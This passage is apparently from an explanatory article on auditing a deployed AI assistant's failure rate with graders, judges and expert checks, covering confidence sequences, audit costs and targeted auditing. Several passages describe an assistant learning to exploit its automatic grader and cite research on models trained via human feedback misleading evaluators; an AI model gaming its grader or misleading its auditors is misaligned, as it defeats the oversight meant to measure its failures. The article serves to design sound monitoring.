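On average, the expert's coin replaces j with y, and the judge's coin then replaces f with y. The score is therefore right on average however bad the grader and the judge are. Since the expert's checks fall on current outputs, this holds even if a new kind of output fools the judge. The variance is

$$\theta(1-\theta)+\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}P(f\ne y)+\frac{1-\rho}{\pi\rho}P(j\ne y)$$

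Suppose again that the assistant fails on 5% of answers and the grader is wrong on 3%. The judge checks 10% of answers and is wrong on 1%, and the expert checks a quarter of the judge's verdicts. The variance is about 0.62. With the same number of expert checks (2.5% of answers) and no judge, it would be 1.22, so the judge roughly halves the variance, and no one has to trust it. If experts checked the full 10% themselves, the variance would be 0.32, as before.

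Chew and Williams replace f and j with predictions fitted to the expert's labels, and prove that the resulting intervals are valid in large samples of a fixed size. The score also works with the confidence sequences described earlier, as long as the company sets the probabilities and predictions using only past data. But the lowest possible score in the example is now −39 instead of −9, which limits bets to about a quarter of their earlier size.

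The same design can be used when human auditors disagree. In Chew and Williams's simulations, two coders labelled 10% of 50,000 items, of which about 43% were truly positive. In three scenarios of increasing difficulty, treating the majority label as the truth gave 95% intervals that contained the true share in only 82%, 57% and 43% of runs. A second coder doesn't solve the problem because both tend to mislabel the same hard items. Intervals based on the expert's labels alone contained the true share in about 94% of runs. Adding the coders' labels through the nested score kept that coverage and made the intervals 19% narrower in the easiest scenario, 11% narrower in the middle one and almost no narrower in the hardest.

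Many projects send the expert only the cases where the auditors disagree, which misses the errors they share. If both auditors overlook the same tenth of all failures, the expert never sees those failures, and a true failure rate of 5% appears as 4.5%. To catch shared errors, the expert must also check a random sample of the cases where the auditors agree. If that sample is 5% of those cases and π is 0.1, each error found there counts 200 times, which makes the estimate noisy when shared errors are common.

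Chew and Williams show that if the expert who makes the final decision is biased, the estimate has the same bias. They define the target as the verdict the adjudication process would reach, so the guarantee is exact for that process but doesn't establish that the process is right.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, do without trusted verdicts. They use at least three imperfect raters, such as three different language models, and estimate each one's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among them. This requires the raters' errors to be independent once the correct verdict and the recorded features of the text are known. With more than three raters, a company can partly test that assumption. But if every rater marks a certain kind of wrong answer as correct, the data look the same as if those answers were correct. Language models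 share many blind spots, so this method is less suited to monitoring than to research where no one can obtain expert labels.

### Auditors who are misled

Auditors can also make more mistakes because the outputs become more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that training on human feedback, or a model of it, raised human evaluators' error rate from 31% to 46% on programming tasks. On questions about a story, their error rate rose from 43% to 58% with one reward model and from 41% to 48% with another.

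However, the experiment has serious flaws. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward model never saw the story, and that the trained model saw too little of it to work out the answer in about 87% of cases. When they fixed these problems in one setting and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. The original figures still suggest that a model that learns to sound right can fool people, but they don't reliably measure how often ordinary training produces such a model.

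People also miss errors that no model was trained to hide. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the visible tests didn't catch. The participants failed to fix 43 of 71 defects, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 cases. Asking auditors how sure they are is therefore a poor way to find their mistakes. Time was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes for defects the participants fixed and 5.8 minutes for those they didn't.

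These were users finishing a task, and professional auditors may do better. But if a company's auditors caught only 28 of every 71 failures, a rise in the true failure rate from 5% to 12% would look like a rise from 2% to 4.7%, so an alarm set at 8% would never sound.

Vigilance may also depend on what auditors have just seen. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds for audits, auditors will overlook a larger share of failures when failures are rare, and b will change with the rate the company wants to measure.

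A better display may not make auditors more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

One precaution costs nothing, which is to hide the grade from the auditor. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two leading answers became more accurate when the model was right but gained almost nothing when it was wrong. An auditor who sees the grade may similarly defer to it. If auditors copy the grade in a random fraction c of cases and judge correctly otherwise, the estimate settles at

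$$\theta + c\,(\bar f-\theta)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average grade. After the assistant learned to exploit the grader in the earlier example, the grader flagged 1.5% of answers while the true failure rate was 5%. Auditors who copied half of the grades would put the rate at 3.25%. Validity would again depend on the grader's accuracy, which the audits were supposed to prevent.

The company can measure its auditors' errors by mixing in answers whose correct verdict it already knows. Suppose the auditors catch 80 of 100 planted failures and wrongly fail 1% of planted successes. An observed failure rate of 5% then corresponds to a true rate of (5 − 1)/0.79, or about 5.1%. With only 100 planted failures, the catch rate is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be from 4.6% to 5.6%. This correction works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as the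 real ones, and the company can't plant kinds of failure that nobody has discovered yet.

### Late and missing verdicts

Even correct verdicts can bias the estimate if they arrive late. Suppose experts need two weeks to confirm a failure that the grader missed, but only a day for anything else. If the company uses the grader's marks for answers still awaiting a verdict, its estimate for the past two weeks will be close to 3% when the true rate is 5%.

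The simplest repair is to process answers in the order the assistant gave them and stop at the oldest pending audit. How far the company can go then depends on when verdicts arrive, but the interval stays valid because this is a stopping rule like any other. The company must fix the grade and the bet for each answer when the answer appears, using only the verdicts it has by then. The drawback is that one slow audit delays the processing of every later answer.

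Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, avoid the wait by changing what they estimate. They study experiments in which outcomes, such as purchases, arrive some time after a customer enters. In audits, the equivalent target is the number of failures that experts would have found by today if the company had sent them every answer. To estimate it, the company divides the number of failures found so far in audited answers by the audit probability.

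Delayed verdicts make the proof harder because the company learns the result of the coin flip days before the verdict. By the time the verdict is due, the company can predict which way the estimation error will jump, so the error is not a martingale given what the company knows. Lindon and Kallus recover a martingale by treating the result of the flip as hidden until the verdict would arrive. The resulting confidence sequence is approximate, like the other asymptotic ones.

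The method also can't use the grader in practice, because a grade may enter the estimate only when the answer's verdict would have arrived, and the company doesn't know that time for answers it never audited. The method also assumes that auditing one answer doesn't delay the verdict on another, which may not hold for a busy team with a single queue. The company needs a separate confidence sequence for each version of an assistant if it wants to compare two this way, because Lindon and Kallus prove that the error in the difference is not a martingale under any ordering of the information.

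Some verdicts never arrive, and if experts tend to skip answers with hard-to-spot failures, the estimate is too low, as in the earlier example where it fell from 5% to 4%. Dropping the grader doesn't remove this bias. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found that when labels were missing for reasons related to their values, every method they tried was biased, including the ordinary estimate from labels alone.

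The company can correct this by following up a random sample of the missing verdicts. If 100 of 1,000 selected answers have no verdict, it can draw 30 of them at random and require a senior expert to finish every one. Each of those verdicts counts 1/(0.1 × 0.3), or about 33 times, and the estimate is again right on average. If the company instead believes that whether a verdict is missing depends only on things it has recorded, such as the length of the answer, it can use those to estimate the chance of a verdict and reweight, but the guarantee then depends on that belief being correct.

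Even without following up on missing verdicts, the company can keep the interval valid by computing the lower end as if every missing verdict were a success and the upper end as if every one were a failure. The same method works for pending audits. But each missing verdict stands for ten answers, so 100 missing verdicts among 1,000 audits widen the interval by about 10 percentage points, while five widen it by half a point.

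## How many audits does monitoring need, and how does the cost grow?

A confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary interval from the same data, so a company that wants to check its results at any time needs more audits to reach the same precision. An automatic grader can reduce the number of audits needed to estimate the failure rate precisely, but it helps much less in showing that a serious failure is rare.

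### The price of looking at any time

The asymptotic sequence described earlier extends either side of the estimate by the ordinary standard error times

$$\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{1}{x}\right)\log\frac{x+1}{\alpha^2}},\qquad x=n\rho^2$$

Waudby-Smith and colleagues show that tuning ρ for a chosen n means solving $\alpha^2e^{x}=x+1$. The logarithm then equals x, so the square root simplifies to $\sqrt{x+1}$. For α = 5%, x ≈ 8.2 and the square root is about 3.04, where an ordinary interval has 1.96.

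The sequence is therefore 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary interval at the time it is tuned for. Because width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the sequence needs 1.55² ≈ 2.4 times as much data to match the ordinary interval's width. With the billing grader and one answer in ten audited, estimating the error rate to within 1 point either side takes about 1,800 audits with an ordinary interval and about 4,300 with a confidence sequence.

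The price rises slowly after that:

| Observations, relative to the tuned number | Width, relative to an ordinary interval | Data needed for equal width |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.95 | 3.8 times |
| The same | 1.55 | 2.4 times |
| 10 times | 1.66 | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 1.82 | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.98 | 3.9 times |

A confidence sequence is wider than it needs to be when it is used at a sample size other than the one it was tuned for. The proportional increase in width is about the same at a tenth of the tuned size as at a thousand times that size, so a company that is unsure when it will need the answer should tune for an early date. After the tuned time, halving the interval's width takes about 4.3 times as many observations, compared with 4 times for an ordinary interval.

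Waudby-Smith and colleagues also give a sequence whose width relative to an ordinary interval grows only like $\sqrt{\log\log n}$, the slowest rate possible. It is a poor choice in practice because it is 2.1 times as wide as an ordinary interval after 1,000 observations, and a sequence tuned for 1,000 observations stays narrower until about 100 million. The total chance of a miss is fixed, so a sequence can only have narrower intervals later if its early ones are wider.

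A company can reduce the amount of data it needs by restricting when it uses the intervals. If it agrees to ignore every interval before observation m, another of their formulas replaces the 3.04 with $\sqrt{7.8+\log(n/m)}$. At observation m this is 2.80, which requires twice the data of an ordinary interval instead of 2.4 times. At every later time, the interval is also narrower than one from a sequence tuned for m. Ignoring the early intervals loses little, because the approximation is unreliable at the start anyway. If the company commits to exactly ten equally spaced looks, Pocock's stricter test level reduces the multiple to 1.7.

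These multiples apply to reaching a confidence interval of a given width. A team that only wants to know whether the error rate is above or below a tolerance can often stop early and avoid some of the extra audits.

### How many audits a grader can save

Suppose the company has recalibrated its grades, so that each one is the probability of failure given what the grader saw. The variance of the verdicts then splits into two parts. Write A for the variance of the predicted verdicts and B for the average variance that remains after prediction. In Gao and colleagues' analysis, the corrected score has variance

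$$A+\frac{B}{\pi}$$

In the example with a 5% failure rate, the grader flags 4% of answers, and three quarters of its flags are correct. This gives A = 0.020 and B = 0.027. If grades were free and unlimited, the company could make the contribution of A arbitrarily small, and only B would determine the number of audits. The company would then need 43% fewer audits than without the grader, a reduction of A/(A + B).

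That fraction is R², the squared correlation between recalibrated grade and verdict. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning that the number of labels needed falls by about R² × 100%. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for such evaluations, reports the gain as an effective sample size, the number of labels that would give an equally narrow interval without a grader. Here 100 audits would have an effective sample size of about 175.

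The share of audits saved depends on the failure rate as well as on the grader. A grader that catches 90% of failures and passes 90% of successes would save 64% of audits if half of all answers failed, 25% if 5% did, and only 7% if 1% did, because wrong flags would then greatly outnumber correct ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reports the same pattern for a related correction, whose advantage over human labels alone is largest near a failure rate of 50% and is absent in some conditions.

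How often a grader agrees with people is the usual measure of its quality, but it is a poor guide to how many audits the grader saves. In the 5% example, a grader that flagged 5% of answers at random would agree with the experts on 90.5% of answers, and its average grade would be correct. But it would save no audits, because its flags are unrelated to which answers failed.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate at grading than the evaluated model is at its own task, no unbiased method can save more than half of the labels. This limit matters most for new models. It holds for 0/1 grades and uniformly sampled labels when the judge is right at least half the time, however many grades the company collects.

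A short count explains most of the result. The judge's mistakes are the failures it misses plus its wrong flags. The model's failures are the ones the judge misses plus the ones it catches. If the mistakes are at least as numerous as the failures, wrong flags are at least as numerous as correct ones, so at most half of the flags are correct. Now write p for the share of answers flagged, q for the share of flags that are correct and θ for the failure rate. Since the judge can't catch more failures than exist, pq ≤ θ, and for any judge whose flags are better than random

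$$R^2=\frac{p\,(q-\theta)^2}{(1-p)\,\theta(1-\theta)}\;\le\;\frac{q-\theta}{1-\theta}\;\le\; q$$

The saving can't exceed the share of flags that are correct, which is at most a half.

The limit does not apply to the grader in the 5% example, because that grader is wrong on only 3% of answers. For such cases, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. In this example, where ε is 0.6, the bound allows a saving of up to 70%, and the actual saving is 43%. After the assistant has learned to exploit the grader, the grader is wrong on 5.5% of answers, so the original limit applies, and the actual saving is under 3%.

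Measured savings are mostly below the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain in effective sample size on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. The effective sample size never more than doubled, except when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of 0/1 grades helped, and pushed the factor slightly above two for one more model. In the earlier studies they review, the gain rarely exceeded 50%, and a 50% gain means a third fewer labels are needed.

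Later work has looked for savings outside the theorem's conditions by choosing which outputs to label. Zhou and colleagues restate the limit and then take this approach. Gao and colleagues also use it. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, their method needed about 870 labels to narrow the sequence to 10 percentage points, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. This 21% saving is relative to the competing method, so it doesn't show how much the judges saved compared with using human labels alone.

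Dorner and colleagues name another exception that suits monitoring better. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, for example when the grader can look up the customer's actual bill. Even a grader that is a weaker model than the assistant may then be more accurate.

### The cheapest audit probability

Grades aren't free, so the company also has to decide how many to buy for each audit. Suppose a grade costs c and an audit costs d. Each output then costs c + dπ on average. To bring the variance of the estimate down to v, the company needs (A + B/π)/v outputs, so the total cost is

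$$\frac{(c+d\pi)(A+B/\pi)}{v}=\frac{Ac+Bd+Ad\,\pi+Bc/\pi}{v}$$

Only the last two terms depend on π. One rises and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

$$\pi=\sqrt{\frac{Bc}{Ad}}$$

The total is then $(\sqrt{Ac}+\sqrt{Bd})^2/v$. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives this rule for any fixed audit rate. If the company hasn't recalibrated the grades, B is the mean squared difference between grade and verdict, and A is the variance of the verdicts minus B. If the formula gives an audit rate above 1, the company should audit everything.

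Ao and colleagues use example prices of $0.01 per grade and $0.20 per human review. A review by a billing expert who has to open the customer's account might cost about $10. The table applies both review prices to the 5% example, for a 95% confidence sequence that extends 1 percentage point on either side of the estimate at the time it is tuned for.

| Price of an audit | Audit probability | Answers graded | Audits | Total cost |
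|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | No grader | 0 | 4,380 | $880 |
| $0.20 | 10% | 26,800 | 2,680 | $800 |
| $0.20 | 26% (cheapest) | 11,600 | 2,980 | $710 |
| $10 | No grader | 0 | 4,380 | $43,800 |
| $10 | 10% | 26,800 | 2,680 | $27,100 |
| $10 | 3.6% (cheapest) | 70,400 | 2,560 | $26,300 |

The grader saves 19% of the cost at best when audits are cheap, and 40% when they are expensive, which is close to the 43% it would save if grades were free. Using an ordinary interval of the same width, which allows only one look at the data, would divide every figure in the table except the audit probabilities by 2.4.

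The company doesn't need to hit the best probability exactly. Doubling or halving it adds about 7% to the cost at the lower audit price and about 1% at the higher one. This helps because nobody knows A and B in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated them either from a related dataset or by labelling all of the first 200 items. At a 5% failure rate, 200 audits would contain only about ten failures, enough to choose π only roughly.

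A more important decision is whether to use the grader at all. The formula can give a probability below 1 even when auditing without a grader would be cheaper, because it assumes that the company pays for the grades either way. Comparing the minimum cost with the cost of audits alone, d(A + B)/v, shows that the grader pays for itself only if

$$R^2>\frac{4cd}{(c+d)^2}$$

If a grade costs one-twentieth as much as an audit, the grader has to explain more than 18% of the variance in the verdicts to be worth paying for. The exploited grader explains under 3%, so using it would waste money. If a grade costs one-thousandth as much as an audit, the threshold drops to 0.4%.

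A product with little traffic may not produce enough answers for the cheapest plan. If the company needs its estimate after 5,000 answers, it has to audit 80% of them, and the cost at the lower price rises from $710 to $850. Angelopoulos and colleagues left such limits to future work and assumed an unlimited supply of outputs to grade. The formula also omits the cost of maintaining the audits, such as re-scoring anchors, which made up nearly a third of the running cost of Li's monitor.

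In their main experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used answers from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often an expensive rater would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. The expensive rater was a majority vote of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to predict that vote. Using the cheap rater and choosing which comparisons to check with the expensive one reached a typical error of 5 percentage points for about 40% of the cost of using the expensive rater alone. Checking comparisons at a fixed rate did almost as well on this dataset. The saving is larger than most in the literature, perhaps because the expensive rater was a language model and so easier for another model to predict than a person would be. The settings for these methods came from other comparisons in the same dataset, and the gains were smaller when the researchers had to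 spend 200 labels on finding the settings first.

Based on its own tests on fixed sets of outputs, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample that the automatic scores help to organise. It recommends more elaborate methods only if they are shown to improve the result when the full cost of the evaluation is counted.

### A floor for rare failures

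A company that wants to certify that a failure is rare still needs audits, even if its grader is nearly perfect. The cost formula is misleading here because B is close to zero for such a grader, which implies that almost no audits are needed. For example, the company might want to certify that its assistant shows customers somebody else's bill less than 1% of the time, when no audit has found a case.

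Consider audits without a grader first. To rule out a rate of m, the gambler bets on successes. Each success multiplies the wealth by 1 + λm, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − m). The largest safe bet is λ = 1/(1 − m), which loses everything on a failure and multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − m) on a success. After n clean audits the wealth is $(1-m)^{-n}$, and it reaches 1/α when

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{-\ln(1-m)}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{m}$$

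For m = 1% and α = 5%, certifying the assistant takes 299 audits if all of them are clean, and no valid method can do it with fewer. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of n clean audits in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which is above 5% when n is less than 299. A rule that certified the assistant sooner would therefore be wrong more than 5% of the time at that error rate.

An ordinary fixed-sample test also needs 299 audits, so being able to look at any time requires no extra audits here. The drawback is that the gambler loses all the wealth after one failure. A gambler who bet half the maximum would keep about half the wealth after a failure, but certification would take 595 clean audits.

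Now add a grader that passes every answer. As long as no audit finds a failure, every corrected score is 0. But an audited failure would still score 1/π, and the gambler has to be able to survive it, so the largest safe bet is 1/(1/π − m). Each score of 0 then multiplies the wealth by

$$1+\frac{m}{1/\pi-m}=\frac{1}{1-\pi m}$$

The wealth reaches 1/α after about ln(1/α)/(πm) outputs. The company audits a fraction π of them, so it again needs about ln(1/α)/m audits. With π = 0.1 and m = 1%, it grades about 3,000 outputs and still audits about 300 of them.

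A better betting strategy would not reduce the number of audits needed. If an assistant never fails, a perfect grader passes every output. If an assistant fails 1% of the time, a grader that misses every failure also passes every output. Only an audit of a failed output can distinguish the two cases. In the second case, the chance that no audit finds a failure in n outputs is $(1-\pi m)^n$, so any method that is valid for every possible grader must wait until this chance falls to α before ruling out that case. A company could use fewer audits if it knew that its grader catches at least half of these failures. But it would have to learn that from audited failures, and it has none. An assistant that exploits the grader could also make the assumption false.

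The floor is inversely proportional to m. Certifying a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean audits, and below 0.01% about 30,000. Raising the confidence by reducing α tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, increases the number of audits needed by only 77%.

If the assistant does fail occasionally, the company needs more. Zhou and colleagues use the general rule that the number of draws is about ln(1/α) divided by the average growth of the logarithm of wealth per draw. Applied to audits without a grader and the best constant bet, it gives these approximate numbers for certifying a rate below 1%:

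| True failure rate | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 440 |
| 0.2% | 620 |
| 0.5% | 1,900 |
| 0.8% | 14,000 |

The grader is useful again when there are failures to catch. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, and the grader catches 60% of failures and is right about three quarters of its flags, as in the 5% example. With an audit probability of 0.1, betting on corrected scores takes about 13,300 outputs and 1,330 audits, roughly 30% fewer than without the grader.

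### Adding up a hundred checkpoints

A company that updates its assistant every week or two will deploy a hundred checkpoints within a few years. Suppose it wants to certify that each of them fails on less than 1% of answers, with at most a 5% chance that any certificate is ever wrong. It restarts at each checkpoint and gives checkpoint k the share α/(k(k + 1)) of the error level. If no audit ever finds a failure, checkpoint k needs about

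$$\frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{k(k+1)}{\alpha}$$

audits. That is about 370 for the first checkpoint and 1,220 for the hundredth. Adding up all hundred gives

$$\frac{100\ln 20+\ln(100!)+\ln(101!)}{0.01}\approx 103{,}000$$

The number of audits per checkpoint grows only with the logarithm of k. It would average about 1,480 over a thousand checkpoints, compared with 1,030 over the first hundred. Most of these audits are needed because auditing starts again at each checkpoint.

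If the company knows beforehand that there will be exactly 100 checkpoints, it can give each one 0.05%. Each checkpoint then needs about 760 audits, for a total of 76,000. The open-ended plan needs about 36% more audits, but the company can continue past 100 checkpoints.

Weaker claims need far fewer audits. A bound on the running average over all checkpoints needs the fewest, and its proof is simple when no audit finds a failure. The failure rate at output i, $\theta_i$, may change at any time, and an audit finds a failure there with probability $\pi\theta_i$. We can define a process that starts at 1, grows by a factor of $1/(1-\pi\theta_i)$ at each output where no audit finds a failure, and drops permanently to zero when one does. Its expected value never changes, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Since $1/(1-\pi\theta_i)$ is at least $e^{\pi\theta_i}$,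 we can be 95% confident that the sum of all the $\pi\theta_i$ stays below ln 20, or about 3, for as long as audits find no failures. If they still have found none once the company has graded enough outputs for 300 expected audits, the running average is below 1% with the same confidence.

| Plan for 100 checkpoints | Audits if none finds a failure | Claim, with at most a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
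| One running average | 300 | The average rate so far is below 1% |
| Spot checks of 10 checkpoints | 5,300 | Those ten are all below 1% |
| Full 5% for every checkpoint | 30,000 | This checkpoint is below 1%, for each one separately |
| Equal split of the 5% | 76,000 | All hundred are below 1% |
| Shares of α/(k(k + 1)) | 103,000 | All are below 1%, however many follow |

At $10 per audit, these plans range from $3,000 to just over $1 million.

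The running average reveals almost nothing about individual versions. With 300 audits spread over a hundred checkpoints, each version gets three. Those three audits would miss a version that failed on 20% of its answers about half the time, and the average would barely move. Spot checks certify only the versions they cover. If ten of the hundred versions were bad and the company chose ten at random to check, it would miss every bad one about a third of the time. Allowing a 5% chance of error at each checkpoint covers every version, but if all of them failed on exactly 1% of answers, about five would wrongly receive a certificate.

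The totals also assume that the audits find no failures. If every version failed on 0.5% of answers, the open-ended plan would take about 670,000 audits without a grader, more than six times as many as with no failures. A company that expects occasional failures would do better to certify a looser limit. With a limit of 2% instead of 1%, the same plan would take about 126,000 audits.

126,000.

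## Does it pay to audit the outputs the grader is unsure about?

Monitoring can take tens of thousands of audits, so it matters which answers the experts check. So far the company has audited every answer with the same probability (uniform auditing). It could instead audit more often where the grader is likely to be wrong. The interval remains valid if the company knows each answer's audit probability and divides that answer's audited contribution to the estimate by it. In theory, targeting audits this way gives a more precise estimate from the same number of audits. In recent experiments, it has sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes done harm.

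### The best audit rule in theory

Write x for everything the company knows about an answer before it decides on an audit, such as the text and the grade. Let p(x) be the probability that such an answer is a failure, and σ²(x) = p(x)(1 − p(x)) the variance of its verdict. Suppose the company has recalibrated its grader, so that the grade is p(x). For a given x, the corrected score then averages p(x). It also varies around p(x), because an audit with probability π(x) adds a correction of (y − p(x))/π(x). The square of that correction averages σ²(x)/π(x), so

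$$\mathrm{Var}(Z)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(p(x)\bigr)+E\!\left[\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{\pi(x)}\right]$$

This is the earlier formula A + B/π with an audit probability that may differ between answers. Only the second term depends on the audit rule. One more audit of a given kind of answer reduces that term in proportion to σ²/π². If this figure is higher for one kind of answer than for another, the company gains by moving audits to the first kind. The best rule makes the figure equal everywhere, which means auditing in proportion to σ:

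$$\pi^*(x)=\bar\pi\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{E[\sigma(x)]}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average audit probability that the budget allows. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. It gives the narrowest interval, though a company that only has to accept or reject an update should place its audits differently.

Gao and colleagues show that the rule reduces the variance by Var(σ)/$\bar\pi$ compared with uniform auditing when no audit probability reaches its upper or lower limit. The gain therefore depends on how much σ differs between answers. In the example with a 5% failure rate, 75% of flagged answers and about 2% of passed ones fail, so σ is 0.43 for flagged answers and 0.14 for passed ones. The best rule audits 28% of flagged answers and 9% of passed ones, which lowers the variance by 11%.

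The gain is larger if the grader also reports how confident it is. Suppose it passes 10% of all answers while unsure about them, and 15% of these are failures. It confidently passes another 86%, of which 0.6% are failures. The best rule audits 37% of flagged answers, 30% of unsure passes and 6.4% of confident passes. This rule cuts the variance by 41%, from 0.27 to 0.16. More than half of the audits still go to confident passes, because there are so many of them.

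### Active inference

Zrnic and Candès brought this idea to machine learning in *Active Statistical Inference* and called it active inference. The method works on a stream of outputs, with a model that keeps learning from the audits, or on a complete batch, with a fixed model. The company computes an uncertainty score for each output and sets the audit probability in proportion to it.

The ideal score is the typical size of the model's error, which nobody knows in advance. For numerical verdicts, Zrnic and Candès train a second model to predict the size of the error. For yes-or-no verdicts, they use

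$$u(x)=2\min\{p(x),\,1-p(x)\}$$

They report needing more than 80% fewer labels in one comparison with ordinary inference. The ordinary method did not use predictions, so that figure combines the benefit of having a model with the benefit of choosing which outputs to label.

When p is small, the yes-or-no score u is about 2p and σ is about the square root of p, so u is roughly proportional to σ², not σ. If the company audits in proportion to σ², then σ²/π is the same for every answer. The second term of the variance formula then equals its value under uniform auditing, and the company gains nothing from predicting uncertainty.

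The table applies different rules to the example with grader confidence. Each one audits 10% of answers on average.

| Audit rule | Flagged | Unsure pass | Confident pass | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.27 |
| In proportion to σ | 37% | 30% | 6.4% | 0.16 |
| In proportion to σ² | 74% | 51% | 2.3% | 0.27 |
| In proportion to u | 83% | 50% | 1.9% | 0.31 |
| Half u, half uniform | 47% | 30% | 6.0% | 0.16 |

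Auditing by u alone is worse than auditing uniformly, because the few audits of confident passes each get a weight of about 50. Zrnic and Candès mix u equally with uniform auditing to guard against very small probabilities. Here, the mix also corrects the scale and comes very close to the best rule.

### Why uniform auditing often does as well

Sfyraki and Wang, in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, tested how much weight to give the uniform part. They first used Zrnic and Candès's code and one of their datasets, a survey on how Americans judged politicians' messages after the 2020 election. Purely uniform auditing gave slightly narrower intervals there than the equal mix. On politeness ratings, wine reviews and simulated data, uniform auditing did about as well as the mix and often better.

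One likely reason is that σ changes slowly when both verdicts are common. A person with a 50% chance of approving of a politician has a σ of 0.5, and a person with a 10% chance has a σ of 0.3. If the survey contained equal numbers of each, perfect targeting would reduce the second term of the variance by only 6%. Errors in the predicted uncertainty could easily cancel that gain.

How active inference controls its budget may also contribute. If the company has collected more labels than planned, the targeted part of the audit probability drops to zero until the schedule catches up. These swings are unrelated to the current output, so they add variance. For example, alternating between audit probabilities of 5% and 15% would raise the second term by a third compared with a steady 10%.

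The same experiments show that retraining the predictive model matters more than targeting. Sfyraki and Wang included a version of uniform auditing that kept its model fixed, and it gave wider intervals than the methods that retrained. One of the retraining methods soon settled on a constant audit probability, yet it did about as well as active inference. Its advantage over the fixed model therefore came from better predictions rather than targeting.

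### What the no-regret result covers

That method came from a theoretical argument. Sfyraki and Wang treat the choice of audit probability as a repeated game. Before each output arrives, the company picks a probability $p_t$ between a minimum β and a maximum τ, the share of outputs that its budget allows it to audit. It then incurs a loss of $e_t/p_t$, where $e_t$ is an estimate of the model's squared error. A no-regret method is one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed probability in hindsight. Theirs sets

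$$p_t=\max\Bigl\{\beta,\ \min\Bigl\{\tau,\ \gamma\sum_{s<t}\frac{e_s}{p_s^2}\Bigr\}\Bigr\}$$

with a constant γ > 0. The sum can only grow, so unless the estimated errors fade away, the probability rises to τ and stays there.

The result covers rules that set the audit probability without looking at the current output and never let it exceed τ. More audits always reduce the variance, so the best such rule is to audit with probability τ, and information about past outputs cannot improve on it.

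The theorem doesn't cover comparisons between uniform auditing and rules that depend on the current output or its grade, such as Neyman allocation. The paper's only evidence against Neyman allocation is experimental. The theorem also doesn't cover budgets that limit only the average audit rate. Under such a budget, a company could gain by auditing more in periods when its grader is less accurate, even if it ignored the individual outputs. If the mean squared error were 0.04 in the first half of a stream and 0.01 in the second, the best plan would audit twice as often in the first half, and the second term of the variance would be 10% smaller than under uniform auditing.

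Sfyraki and Wang also prove a bound on the estimation error that holds at every step at once, but it is of little use for monitoring. Their running estimate divides the sum of scores so far by the total number of outputs planned. Halfway through, the estimate is only about half the true rate, so the bound must be wide enough to cover the missing half.

### Learning the rule from past audits

The best recent evidence for targeting comes from Gao and colleagues, who learn σ directly from human labels instead of taking it from the judges' stated confidence. In their main experiments, the budget allows audits of 20% of outputs. The procedure works as follows:

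1. Audit uniformly until there are at least 30 labels.
2. Train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on the audited outputs to predict both the verdict and its variance, counting each audit in inverse proportion to its probability.
3. Set the audit probability in proportion to the predicted σ, scaled to meet the budget, but never below 5%.
4. Retrain after every 50 outputs.

They combine this rule with empirical likelihood. This method gives each output a weight, chosen so that the weighted data exactly match a candidate rate. The weights must also satisfy conditions that hold whatever the true rate is. For example, the audited outputs, once reweighted, should have the same average grade as all outputs. The more unequal the weights have to be, the stronger the evidence against the candidate. In practice, this leads to a bet on corrected scores, with grades that the method recalibrates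 using past data. Gao and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, learning the recalibration along the way loses none of the evidence.

They tested the complete method on three datasets with human labels. The table gives the average number of labels needed to narrow a 95% confidence sequence to 10 percentage points.

| Quantity estimated | Gao and colleagues' method | Best competing method | Saving |
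|---|---|---|---|
| How often a language model's choice matches people's (Chatbot Arena) | About 870 | About 1,100 | 21% |
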